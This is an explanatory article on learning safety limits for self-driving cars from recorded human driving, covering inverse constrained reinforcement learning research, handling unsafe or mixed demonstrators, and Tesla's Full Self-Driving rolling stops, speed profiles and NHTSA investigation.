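J(π, f) is the expected total of f that policy π collects on a trip, π_E is the recorded driver, r is the driver's known reward, c is the cost function and λ is its weight. The policy trainer makes the expression small by earning more than the driver at little cost. The constraint chooser makes it large by finding costs that the policy incurs and the driver avoids. In practice, the algorithm repeats two steps:

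1. Train the policy that earns the most reward while costing no more, under the current c, than the driver's own behaviour.
2. Compare the driver with all the policies trained so far, and choose a new c that makes the policies expensive and the driver cheap.

For the hurried driver, the first policy might take every gap the car can fit into. If the driver never took a gap shorter than four seconds, the chooser penalizes those shorter gaps. The next policy waits for a gap of at least four seconds, as the driver did, and the chooser has little left to correct.

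Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the cost functions produced in this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the driver. The policy's real cost exceeds the driver's by at most ε̄T, where T is the number of decisions in a trip and ε̄ measures how far the chooser's picks fell short of the best single pick in hindsight. ε̄ approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The driver must be safe but need not be especially skilful, and the real cost function must be among the chooser's candidates.

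The theorem covers the car's behaviour on this driver's task but doesn't guarantee that the learned limit is correct. If two cost functions differ only in places the driver never went, they fit the recording equally well.

### Why one purpose is not enough

A policy trained in the style of maximum entropy IRL occasionally tries every option, including side streets that the driver ignored. The part of the algorithm that chooses the limits can then improve its score by forbidding every side street. The resulting policy drives much like the driver did, but a car that needs to take one of those streets can't use the policy.

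Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that an idealized version of their single-driver method ends up reproducing the driver's behaviour, because it keeps ruling out better-scoring alternatives until only that behaviour is left. This works well for imitating the driver but poorly for a car with a different destination.

Kim and colleagues address this by learning from several drivers with different known rewards. The game sums the expression above over all the drivers, with one shared c and a separate λ for each. The chooser may now pick only cost functions under which every driver's average cost is zero or less. If one driver took the side street, the chooser can no longer pick a cost function that forbids it. Each new purpose removes some needless limits in this way, but a limit remains if many drivers would have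 gained from breaking it and didn't.

How much the car can do beyond what the recorded drivers did depends on the list of candidate limits. If every candidate is a minimum gap in seconds, a gap learned from left turns also applies to a car going straight on. If the candidates include every possible function of position and speed, the chooser can again forbid places just because nobody drove there. The developer makes a similar choice when picking CoCoRL's features.

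A second theorem covers new tasks, provided that they and the old tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. Given enough recorded tasks, the car will on average be almost as safe as the drivers and earn almost as much reward. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the trip length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions. Because the average is over tasks, the car may still be unsafe on an unusual one. The theorem doesn't cover a car that goes straight on where every recorded driver turned, because that task had no chance of appearing in the recordings.

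Recovering the real limit exactly requires much more. In a model with S situations and A actions, the cost function has S × A unknown values, and Kim and colleagues' condition requires a distinct driver for each one. With 80 situations and three actions, that is 240 drivers. Each driver must make the best possible choices, reach the limit and not be a mixture of the others. Each must also take every available action some of the time, so a driver who never drives into a pedestrian doesn't qualify. Kim and colleagues call the condition strong and argue that developers don't need exact recovery, since a car only has to know the limits where it has some reason to go.

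### Tests on a simulated robot

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In two single-task experiments, the robot earned reward for moving forward, subject to a hidden limit on its speed or position. Policies trained with access to the limit supplied 20 demonstrations each.

The error in the learned speed limit fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten, against a true limit of 0.75. The error in the position limit fell from 0.052 to 0.000. The researchers' version of an earlier method had errors of 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position. The new policies also earned more than the demonstrators in both experiments, though the policy with the speed limit broke it slightly more than they did. These results came from three random seeds, and the researchers made the problem easier by considering only limits that were linear in the relevant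 quantity.

The multi-task experiment used a maze with ten goals. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for doing so, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on one goal learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate limit for each goal and then taking the average or maximum of the ten also failed. Training one network on all ten goals together recovered the maze approximately, and the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety.

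The maze experiment supports the argument for varied purposes quite directly, since the map was usable or useless depending on the number of goals. But none of these experiments used real driving, and the researchers knew every demonstrator's reward because they had written it. They mention off-road driving as a possible future application.

### Limits learned from motorway recordings

Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, applied constraint learning to overhead camera recordings of traffic on the US-101 highway. They had to give every driver a purpose, so they assumed that each one wanted to travel close to the speed limit, avoid jerky movements and end up in the lane the car was actually in five seconds later.

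For each recording, a planner compared 91 possible paths, combining seven sideways positions with 13 speeds, and chose the best one that the current limit allowed. If part of that path looked unlike anything in the recordings, the algorithm labelled that part forbidden. A neural network learned to separate the forbidden examples from the real driving, and the process repeated. The resulting network mapped where a car could go, given the vehicles around it.

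With this map, 0.5% of the planned paths led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases the planner found no permitted path, which Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute to overly strict limits. Each test covered only one short plan, and the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did. One collision in 200 plans would be far too many on a real road, although a real car would revise its plan as it went.

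Nobody knows what limits the drivers on US-101 were observing, so the learned map can't be checked against them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by replacing the human demonstrators. It puts a computer-controlled car into 3,041 traffic scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with the real drivers as the surrounding traffic. The researchers imposed a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) in one test and a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars in another. They trained policies to respect these limits and kept only the drives that stayed within them.

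The researchers then used four learning methods to recover the limits. The results were poor, even though the methods had the correct reward and only law-abiding demonstrations. The learned policies broke the speed limit on 14% to 33% of test drives and the distance limit on 19% to 41%. The method with the lowest rates, which turns the inferred limit into a penalty, drove so badly that its average reward was −19.3 in the speed test and −17.0 in the distance test. The researchers' own method scored −0.9 and 4.6, but it broke the limits on 24% and 31% of drives.

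Gaurav and colleagues learned from the human drivers in highD, using about 100 recordings. Their method learns a limit on an average, which they call a *soft constraint*. It used only the car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance from the car in front. The learned limit was 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at 40, or about three to four seconds at either speed. Two other methods gave limits of up to 4.5 seconds at the higher speed. Drivers plausibly leave more room at higher speeds, but we can't tell from the recordings whether they thought three seconds was the minimum or just found it comfortable.

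The same researchers also used about 1,000 lane changes from exiD, another set of German motorway recordings, choosing only those with no other vehicles nearby. The algorithm learned a limit on sideways speed. At 10 metres from the middle of the target lane, the car had to be moving towards it at 1 metre per second or more, while at 2.5 metres any sideways speed was acceptable. Gaurav and colleagues consider this limit reasonable, and it is a reasonable description of lane changes. But a rule that the car must head for its target lane is hardly a safety limit. The algorithm seems to have learned the drivers' purpose as a constraint, even though the developers had already supplied a goal.

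### How sure the developer can be

A limit learned from a few drives deserves less trust than one learned from thousands. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the developer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The algorithm then looks for a limit that is at least as strict as the real one with that probability.

It does this by estimating a range of values for how acceptable each piece of driving is, then using a pessimistic value from that range, whereas earlier methods used the average. With few recordings, the range is wide and the limit is strict. More recordings narrow the range and can loosen the limit. If the car can't earn enough reward at the chosen confidence level, the developer knows to collect more data.

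At 70% confidence, the method had fewer violations and earned more reward than four earlier methods in the benchmark's two motorway tests. In a separate test with a simulated walking robot, raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward, as expected. But the confidence level accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from having too few recordings. The method assumes that the reward function is correct and that the demonstrators make no mistakes, so it can assign high confidence to a limit inferred from the wrong reward function.

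Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, avoid specifying the drivers' purposes. Their system learned from drone recordings of a junction in the inD dataset, using 80% of 384 vehicle paths. It gives each small movement a score, φ, that should be low when the movement resembles what people did:

p(next state | current state) ∝ exp(−φ)

A planner then looks for a quick route on which φ never exceeds 0.05. Geng and colleagues set the other limits by hand, including a top speed of 50 km/h and a minimum distance of 10 metres from the vehicle in front.

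Without retraining, the system had a violation rate of 0.00% for the learned limit on both motorway recordings from highD and roundabout recordings from a third dataset, rounD. But keeping to that limit didn't always keep the car clear of other vehicles. The violation rates for the constraint labelled "collision", which the paper defines by the 10-metre distance, were 4.58% on highD and 4.70% on rounD.

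The perfect score is also weak evidence that the limit is right. The paper's training formula rewards low values of φ on recorded movements and contains nothing that raises φ elsewhere. A function close to zero everywhere would do well in training, and no car could violate it. The system apparently learned more than that, since the paper includes maps in which the forbidden areas come to match real obstacles, but the violation rate alone doesn't show that it did.

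### When the assumed purpose is wrong

For a few seconds on a motorway, "make progress in your lane" probably describes what most drivers want fairly well. It is much less adequate in a city, because a developer who works out the route afterwards still doesn't know how much the driver cared about arriving early.

Take a driver who does 40 km/h along an empty street where the car could do 60. The developer has to assume either that this person wanted to save time or that they wanted a calm ride. If the driver wanted to save time, the best policy without a limit would go at 60, and the algorithm explains the difference with a limit of 40. If the driver wanted a calm ride and liked 40 best, there is no difference to explain and the algorithm infers no limit. The recording is the same in both cases, so the result depends entirely on the assumption:

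| What was really going on | Developer assumes the driver wanted to save time | Developer assumes the driver wanted a calm ride |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was slow by choice, and 60 was safe | Limit of 40: too strict | No limit: harmless here |
| The driver was in a hurry, but anything over 40 was unsafe | Limit of 40: correct | No limit: dangerous |

The algorithm can't detect the mistake, because some limit always fits the driving. Gaurav and colleagues' proof uses one that caps the total reward at whatever the driver earned. For the slow driver, this in effect forbids making more progress than they did. The researchers expect that if drivers fall short of the assumed aim, their method will find alternative limits under which the driving looks ideal.

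Recordings of other drivers can correct the error. If someone else drove at 60 km/h on the same street, Kim and colleagues' method would drop the 40 km/h limit, since it considers only limits that every driver respected. Gaurav and colleagues' method treats all the recordings as one driver's. If half the drivers chose to drive at 40 and the rest drove at 60, and the cost is proportional to speed, it would cap the average speed at 50, which is too slow for a car that needs to arrive quickly.

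The correction works only if the drivers were in comparable situations. Thousands of drivers meet similar situations on a motorway, but in a city the safe speed may depend on a combination of a parked van, a narrow pavement and a child with a ball that perhaps only one recorded driver met.

None of the driving experiments measured how much harm comes from assuming the wrong purpose for a driver. In the benchmark, the researchers knew the true limits, but they had also written the demonstrators' reward. When the demonstrators were people, the researchers knew neither the true limits nor the reward.

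A cautious developer could infer a limit under each of several plausible purposes and keep the strictest one. For the driver on the empty street, that limit is 40 km/h, which is also the highest speed CoCoRL would allow if that driver's recording were the only one.

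## Demonstrations that include unsafe drivers

Suppose the real limit on speeding is 20% of trips, and the recorded drivers speed on anywhere from 0% to 20% of theirs. CoCoRL infers the right limit. If the developer then adds one driver who speeds on 50% of trips, the convex hull stretches to 50%, and the car can speed two and a half times as often as it should. Adding a thousand safe drivers won't shrink the hull, because it always includes the most extreme driver. Kim and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since it is restricted to limits that every driver respected.

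Larger datasets are more likely to include an unsafe driver. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to do well at the simulated intersection. If 1% of drivers break the limit, the chance that 200 randomly chosen drivers include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

An average is less sensitive to a single unsafe driver. Gaurav and colleagues' method treats all the recordings as one driver's, so if 99 drivers speed on 20% of trips and one speeds on 50%, it would estimate a limit of about 20.3%. But if the 99 speed on only 5% of trips, the estimate falls to about 5.5%, which is close to the typical driver's rate but far below the real limit. A developer could instead discard the most extreme 1% of drivers, but that works only if about 1% of them are unsafe.

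### Why a driver looks unsafe

In a hypothetical set of recordings, most vehicles stay three seconds behind the one in front, but three drivers stay only one and a half seconds behind. The first has misjudged the distance. The second knows the gap is short and accepts it to save time. The third is driving a small car with good brakes, while most of the other recordings come from loaded lorries.

All three cases produce the same following distance in the data, but each needs a different response. The misjudgement is a lapse of skill, and the developer wants the car to ignore it. The hurried driver may be very skilful, so looking for mistakes won't help, and the developer has to decide how much risk the car should take. The driver of the small car has done nothing wrong, and the best remedy is to learn separate limits for cars and lorries.

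### Scoring each driver's skill

*Imitating the Imperfect* proposes LEOS-IL, a method for handling lapses of skill with almost no labelling. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one optimal and one poor, and differ only in the proportions. A demonstrator's expertise, α, is the share of their recorded moments that come from the optimal policy.

The method trains a network to guess which demonstrator produced each moment. Suppose drivers A and B supply equal amounts of data and have expertise of 0.9 and 0.1. If f is the probability that a moment is optimal, the probability that it came from A is:

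P(A) = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

If the network gives a 90% probability that a moment came from A, f must be 1. If it can't distinguish the two drivers, f is 0.5. This converts the network's estimate of who was driving into a score for how good the driving was.

In practice nobody knows the drivers' expertise, so LEOS-IL has to estimate it at the same time:

1. Guess each demonstrator's expertise at random, between 0.1 and 0.9.
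2. Train the scoring network using these guesses.
3. Replace each guess with the share of that demonstrator's moments that scored above 0.5, and repeat from step 2.
4. Start again if all the demonstrators come out nearly equal, which suggests that the training failed.
5. Ask an expert to check a few moments, because the method can separate the two ways of behaving without knowing which is the good one. The researchers used five questions, but one worked about as well.

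A policy then learns by trial and error, with the scores as its reward. The method keeps correcting the scores during this stage.

The experiments used four simulated robots and six artificial demonstrators, whose data combined moments from a fully trained policy with moments from an early, clumsy version of it. In the main test, the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. These are the average rewards:

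| Robot | LEOS-IL | Best other method on the same data | Imitation of the optimal moments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| Cheetah | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Walker | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |

LEOS-IL earned at least twice as much reward as any other method that used the mixed data, and its estimates of expertise were within 0.004 of the truth on average. In a harder test, where every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15, it still beat the others, but its first stage labelled far too many moments as optimal. For the ant, only 52% of the moments it labelled optimal were correct, but the second stage raised this to 98%.

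LEOS-IL also requires a rough estimate of what share of the data is good. The researchers supplied the true figure, which was 10% in the harder ant test. When they set the method to treat the top 15% as optimal instead, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,663, and with the top 20% it fell to 1,757. Using only the top 5% barely reduced the reward, to 5,888. A developer who isn't sure how much of the driving is good should therefore guess low.

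None of the robots drove on a road, and LEOS-IL's assumption of a single optimal policy is a poor fit for traffic in which drivers have different goals. At a junction, the most obvious difference between two drivers may be that they turn in different directions or that one is in a hurry. LEOS-IL would treat either difference as a difference in skill, and would then use the expert's answers to decide which destination or pace was "optimal".

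### Sorting drivers by the limits they keep

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) deals with drivers who obey different limits. Its example is that lorries and cars keep different distances from other vehicles. Vehicle types are often missing from traffic recordings or recorded unreliably, so the method has to infer the groups itself.

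The method classifies whole trips, because a lorry and a car may behave identically for seconds at a time. A network learns how likely each combination of situation and action is for each group. The method then puts each trip in the group for which the whole trip is most probable. If each moment of a trip is 1.5 times as likely for a lorry as for a car, a single moment is weak evidence. But 20 such moments, treated as independent, give odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of a lorry.

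The method next infers a limit for each group, much as other inverse constraint learning methods do. It then trains a policy for each group under the new limits, with an extra incentive to behave like that group and unlike the others. It then repeats the whole process.

Qiao and colleagues tested this in gridworlds and on simulated robots. In a gridworld with three groups, the new policies never broke their group's limit, while a method that learned one limit for all groups broke the limits of two groups on every run. In the robot tests, the cheetah policies had no violations, but the swimmer policies broke the limits in 55% of runs for one group and 28% for the other.

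The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. Allowing three groups when the data contained two did no harm, but allowing two when the data contained three made one group's limit wrong every time.

Sorting drivers into groups solves only part of the problem of unsafe drivers. If the person who speeds on 50% of trips belongs to a group of similar drivers, the method can learn a limit of 20% for most people and 50% for that group. This keeps the group from raising the 20% limit, but the algorithm doesn't rank the two limits, so somebody still has to choose between them. The method also assumes that the groups differ because of their limits, and it must be given the drivers' reward. If that reward doesn't reflect that some drivers wanted to turn left, the method could put them in their own group and infer that right turns were forbidden to them.

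### Shared safety in conflicting preferences

People can also show what they consider safe by judging driving instead of doing it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses data in which each user says which of two short recordings they prefer. Users want different things, but all dislike unsafe behaviour. A user's score for a recording is the sum of a personal reward and a shared penalty, K, for every unsafe step.

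If K is large enough, every user prefers every safe recording to every unsafe one, and a single reward function learned from all the comparisons will rank them in that order too. Lin and Brown prove this for K greater than 2L × R, where L is the number of steps in a recording and R is the largest personal reward or loss possible in one step. With 64 steps and a maximum of 1 per step, K has to exceed 128. They used a K of 10 in their experiments because larger penalties made it hard for the simulated agents to explore, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results below.

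A single reward function also reflects the majority's preferences. If most of the comparisons come from people who like driving slowly, a car trained on that reward will go slowly even when its task requires speed. Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a range of *skills*, policies that each suit one kind of user. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each moment and is rewarded only for the task. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, any combination of them will also avoid unsafe actions.

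On six simulated control tasks, agents trained with two versions of this method committed 2% and 3% as many safety violations as an agent trained on the task alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward achieved by a method that was given the true safety rule. Adding the single learned reward to the task reward with equal weights led to 5% as many violations but only 82% of the reward.

None of these tests involved driving, although the paper uses it to introduce the problem. Three tasks involve moving a ball, three involve controlling an ant, a swimmer and a cheetah, and a small extra test involves choosing between written replies about pets. The task closest to driving requires the ball to travel between two walls at a given speed. The simulated users wanted a speed of either 0 or 5, and the new tasks required speeds in between. This resembles a car having to follow priorities that no single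 driver had, but programs rather than people generated all the preferences.

The guarantee also depends on users agreeing about what is unsafe. Lin and Brown consider users who count the same things as dangerous but tolerate different amounts of danger, and conclude that the only limit they all share is the most permissive one. With tolerances of 20% and 50%, the shared limit is again 50%.

Limits on totals, such as time spent speeding, cause another problem when a car switches between skills. Suppose the car speeds only in the first half of a trip under one skill and only in the second half under another. If it switches from the first skill to the second at the midpoint, it speeds for the whole trip, twice as long as under either skill alone. Lin and Brown suggest keeping each skill for longer. Using one skill for the whole trip removes the problem but leaves the car less able to adapt.

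They also flipped some of the users' answers at random. Safety got worse as they flipped more answers, but task performance hardly changed. A developer who checked only whether the car completed its routes could easily miss the decline in safety.

### How the mix of data changes the car

Changing whose driving goes into the data can make a car much more or less cautious, even when the reward and training method stay the same. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) tested this at Toyota in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from the recorded consequences of actions without doing any new driving.

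The recordings came from existing driving models in a simulator that generates realistic camera images. To get a variety of good and bad driving, the researchers added random errors to the models' planned paths. They also recorded a policy that chose its actions entirely at random. They then trained a car on each set of recordings and tested it in 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, such as a vehicle cutting in from the side:

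| Training data | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model with small errors | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| Same model with larger errors | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Random actions | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| Small errors and random actions | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| Small and larger errors | 46.5% | 28.1% |

The car that completed the most of its route also crashed most often in dangerous scenes. In one example, a car trained partly on random actions swerved around a stationary vehicle, while one trained on small and larger errors stopped behind it.

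Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that carrying straight on looks good in data with wild driving because most of the alternatives are terrible. A car trained on this data will keep going even when it should stop. In less varied data, the same ordinary actions repeatedly lead to crashes, so the car learns to avoid them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

Combining data with small errors and data with larger ones gave the best balance between safety and progress, and neither kind did nearly as well alone. The researchers conclude that good data should contain nearly optimal driving along with mistakes that the driver can still recover from. However, the dangerous test had only 20 scenes, and a 28% collision rate is still very high. Random errors added to a driving model also have little in common with the way a person drives when late for work. The study therefore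 shows that the mix of data can shift the balance between safety and progress, but not how many hurried drivers a developer should include.

### What careful drivers never show

A dataset that contains only safe driving can also produce an unsafe car. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an early example using an 8 × 8 grid. An agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one without entering unsafe squares, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps.

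The researchers gave an IRL algorithm 10,000 of the expert's trips, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe square. The algorithm learned that the goal was valuable but gave the unsafe squares much the same reward as their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe square.

Those 10,000 trips were not typical of the expert, who would normally enter an unsafe square on about 2,460 of every 10,000. Removing every trip that went wrong hid how dangerous the expert's route was, even though it is a natural way to clean a dataset, and additional successful trips would not have revealed the danger.

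Zhou and Li added examples of failure that nobody had to demonstrate. The developer sets a maximum probability of entering an unsafe square, and a program called a model checker calculates the exact probability for each new policy. If the probability exceeds the maximum, the model checker lists enough of the policy's unsafe paths to prove it. The learner then looks for a reward function that keeps the policy close to the expert's behaviour and away from those paths. The new policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe square when the limit was 20%, and a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%.

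This policy was safer than the expert, but only because the developer had specified which squares were unsafe and supplied an exact model of how the agent moved. Doing this for city traffic is much harder.

CoCoRL errs toward caution instead. If careful drivers never get close to another car, and the developer measures closeness, any driving that gets close falls outside the hull and is ruled out. The car may then drive too cautiously, but it won't treat getting close as ordinary driving.

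### Does filtering out risky drivers remove examples of recovery?

Demonstrations from unsafe drivers probably help a car learn to handle dangerous situations. Someone who follows too closely has to brake hard when the car in front slows, and a careful driver rarely needs to. Hard braking is the right response to a situation that the driver should have avoided. Without such examples, a self-driving car has less data on how to respond when it ends up too close, either through its own error or because someone cuts in.

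Codevilla and colleagues' policy completed far fewer journeys when it was trained without recordings of drivers correcting a drift. The recordings left out the drift itself, so a policy trained on them learned to return to its lane without learning to leave it.

The robot results in *Imitating the Imperfect* are weak evidence for the same conclusion. LEOS-IL did better than imitating only the optimal moments for three of the four robots in the main test, which the paper attributes partly to LEOS-IL's use of the poor data. But the two methods used different algorithms, and for the swimmer and walker the difference was smaller than the variation in the results. When nearly all the data were poor, imitating only the optimal moments worked better for three of the four robots.

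The Toyota study offers a way to learn from bad driving without copying it. Noguchi and Yamamoto took the actions to imitate from recordings of human driving, and used error-filled recordings to teach the car which actions led to crashes. A version that only imitated the actions from human driving completed 31.8% of its ordinary routes and crashed in 38.2% of the dangerous tests. Also learning which actions led to crashes raised route completion to 52.8% and cut crashes to 29.9%. When the car imitated the error-filled recordings, it crashed in 17.9% of the dangerous tests but completed only 16.0% of its ordinary routes.

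Keeping only the good moments from a risky driver makes sense for teaching a car how to recover, but not for inferring limits with CoCoRL. Suppose a driver speeds half the time and is too close to other cars 5% of the time, always at low speed. Deleting all the speeding halves the length of the recording, so the driver now appears to be too close 10% of the time, and the hull may stretch to include that higher rate. To infer limits, the developer has to keep or discard the driver's recordings as a whole.

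None of these studies removed risky drivers from a dataset and then measured how well a car trained on the remaining data recovered from trouble. A company that selects good driving from its customers' recordings, as Tesla does, has to decide whether a well-judged emergency stop counts as good driving when the driver had been following too closely.

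## Tesla: stop signs, speeding and learning from customers' driving

Tesla trains its cars on selected recordings of its customers' driving, and most people don't stop completely at stop signs. But the 53,822 cars it recalled in 2022 for rolling through stop signs were following a rule that Tesla's engineers had written, not imitating customers.

### The programmed rolling stop

The recalled cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla explained the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would pass a stop sign without stopping only if:

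1. the driver had turned the function on in the settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. it could see well enough on the approach; and
7. every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

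If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Sharp cut-offs like these are typical of a hand-written rule. A network that had learned rolling stops from people would probably have changed its behaviour gradually, not at exactly 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) or whenever one road's speed limit was above 30 mph.

Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020. It met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on the recall the day after the second meeting, and turned the function off with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries. The objection in NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) is that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

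Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who studies the safety of self-driving cars, made a more specific objection to the Associated Press at the time. Towns often use all-way stops to protect children where there is no crossing guard, and he asked what would happen if the software didn't classify a child in the road as "relevant". The car would then roll through the stop sign towards the child. A car that always stops at the sign gives the child some protection even if its cameras have missed them.

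### Training on customers' driving

Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with version 12 of FSD, which Elon Musk demonstrated in a live video in August 2023. In *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Kothari (2023) reports Musk's claim that the car had no lines of code for stopping at stop signs, slowing down for speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists, and had learned to do these things from videos recorded by customers' cars. Musk said that version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had almost none of it.

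At one intersection during the drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people really stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted on it.

This is the best public evidence that a Tesla copied a traffic violation from people. If the ordinary recordings had taught the car to stop, Tesla would not have needed special training. But the evidence is remarks in a live video and one rolling stop, not an experiment, and the 0.5% figure depends heavily on how Tesla defined a stop.

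If the figure is accurate, a million random recordings of drivers at stop signs would include about 5,000 complete stops. If all the other drivers rolled through at 4 mph, a policy trained with squared error would learn to slow to the average minimum speed, 3.98 mph. A policy that outputs probabilities and matches the drivers' proportions would stop completely at one sign in 200. To make complete stops 90% of the training data, Tesla would have to count each one about 1,790 times, and a policy that matched those new proportions would still roll through one sign in ten.

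Tesla could instead discard every recording of a rolling stop, but the remaining 5,000 might be misleading. People may come to a full stop mainly because someone is crossing or another car has priority. A network trained on those recordings could learn to stop for pedestrians and ignore the sign. To teach it to stop at an empty intersection, Tesla would need recordings of people doing so, which are probably even rarer. Tesla doesn't appear to have explained how it did the special training.

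The methods that infer shared limits wouldn't help either, because hardly anybody comes to a full stop at stop signs. If a developer gave CoCoRL recordings of typical drivers and measured how often they failed to stop, CoCoRL would infer that rolling through nearly every sign was acceptable. The developer has to take this rule from the law instead.

Tesla filters its recordings. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson reports that the project had analysed 10 million clips from customers' cars by early that year. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told him that the team used only clips in which people had handled a situation well. Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, assessed the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". During the 2023 drive, Musk said that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve the driving.

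This is a sensible way to remove lapses of skill, because a grader can usually recognise a driver who drifts out of a lane or brakes far too late. But graders also make a choice about risk when they decide whether a quick merge was skilful or pushy. The five-star standard reflects the passenger's point of view, and a passenger may well prefer a smooth roll through an empty intersection to a complete stop. That may be one reason Tesla had to treat stop signs separately.

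Tesla now gives European regulators a similar description of the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission that asks for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance, states that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists obeying traffic rules and signals, keeping a safe distance and avoiding collisions among the properties that emerge from this learning. It is plausible that the network learns to obey rules that good drivers reliably follow, such as waiting at a red light, but much less plausible that it learns to obey rules they routinely break.

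### Speed profiles

Grading the clips pushes every car towards the same attitude to risk, but Tesla's speed profiles let the user change it. One profile, "Mad Max", drew NHTSA's attention in October 2025 because it makes the car drive faster than the other profiles do.

Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla didn't immediately respond to questions about the mode but reposted a social media description of it. According to that post, the car weaves through traffic at an incredible pace while remaining smooth, and "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." By choosing a mode, the user sets how the car prioritizes risk.

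Some drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA said it was gathering more information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The drivers' reports don't establish how often the cars sped or by how much.

If a car speeds because its user selected Mad Max, the main cause is Tesla's decision to offer that profile, regardless of what the car learned from people. It's unclear how the profile works. Tesla might apply a higher speed ceiling to the same network, or it might train the network on faster drivers and give it the profile as an input, like the style-conditioned policies described earlier. The second approach would need recordings of people in a hurry, many of which would presumably be rejected by graders looking for five-star driving.

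Driving 20 miles of motorway at 80 mph instead of 70 saves the user about two minutes but increases the car's kinetic energy by 31%, which endangers other road users as well as the user. Drivers also had to choose to turn on the rolling stop, and Tesla still recalled it.

### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA was already investigating FSD when it asked about Mad Max. It had opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured and nobody died. Most of the reports concerned intersections:

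| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Official crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, not staying stopped at one, or displaying the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane meant for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports appear in more than one row. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

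The reports don't give a violation rate, because many drivers never complain to a regulator and some complaints may be mistaken. NHTSA is mainly asking whether the person supervising the car gets enough warning to prevent an unexpected manoeuvre, rather than why the network behaves as it does.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. That day, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to cover how the car classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the car's map, and what the car planned to do.

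Tesla was supposed to answer by 19 January 2026 but asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's explanation that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Many of these records had nothing to do with traffic violations, so the total doesn't show how many violations there were. NHTSA extended most of the deadlines to 23 February. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla then obtained a second extension, to 9 March, for crash data including video. In a further memo, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and its changes to the software.

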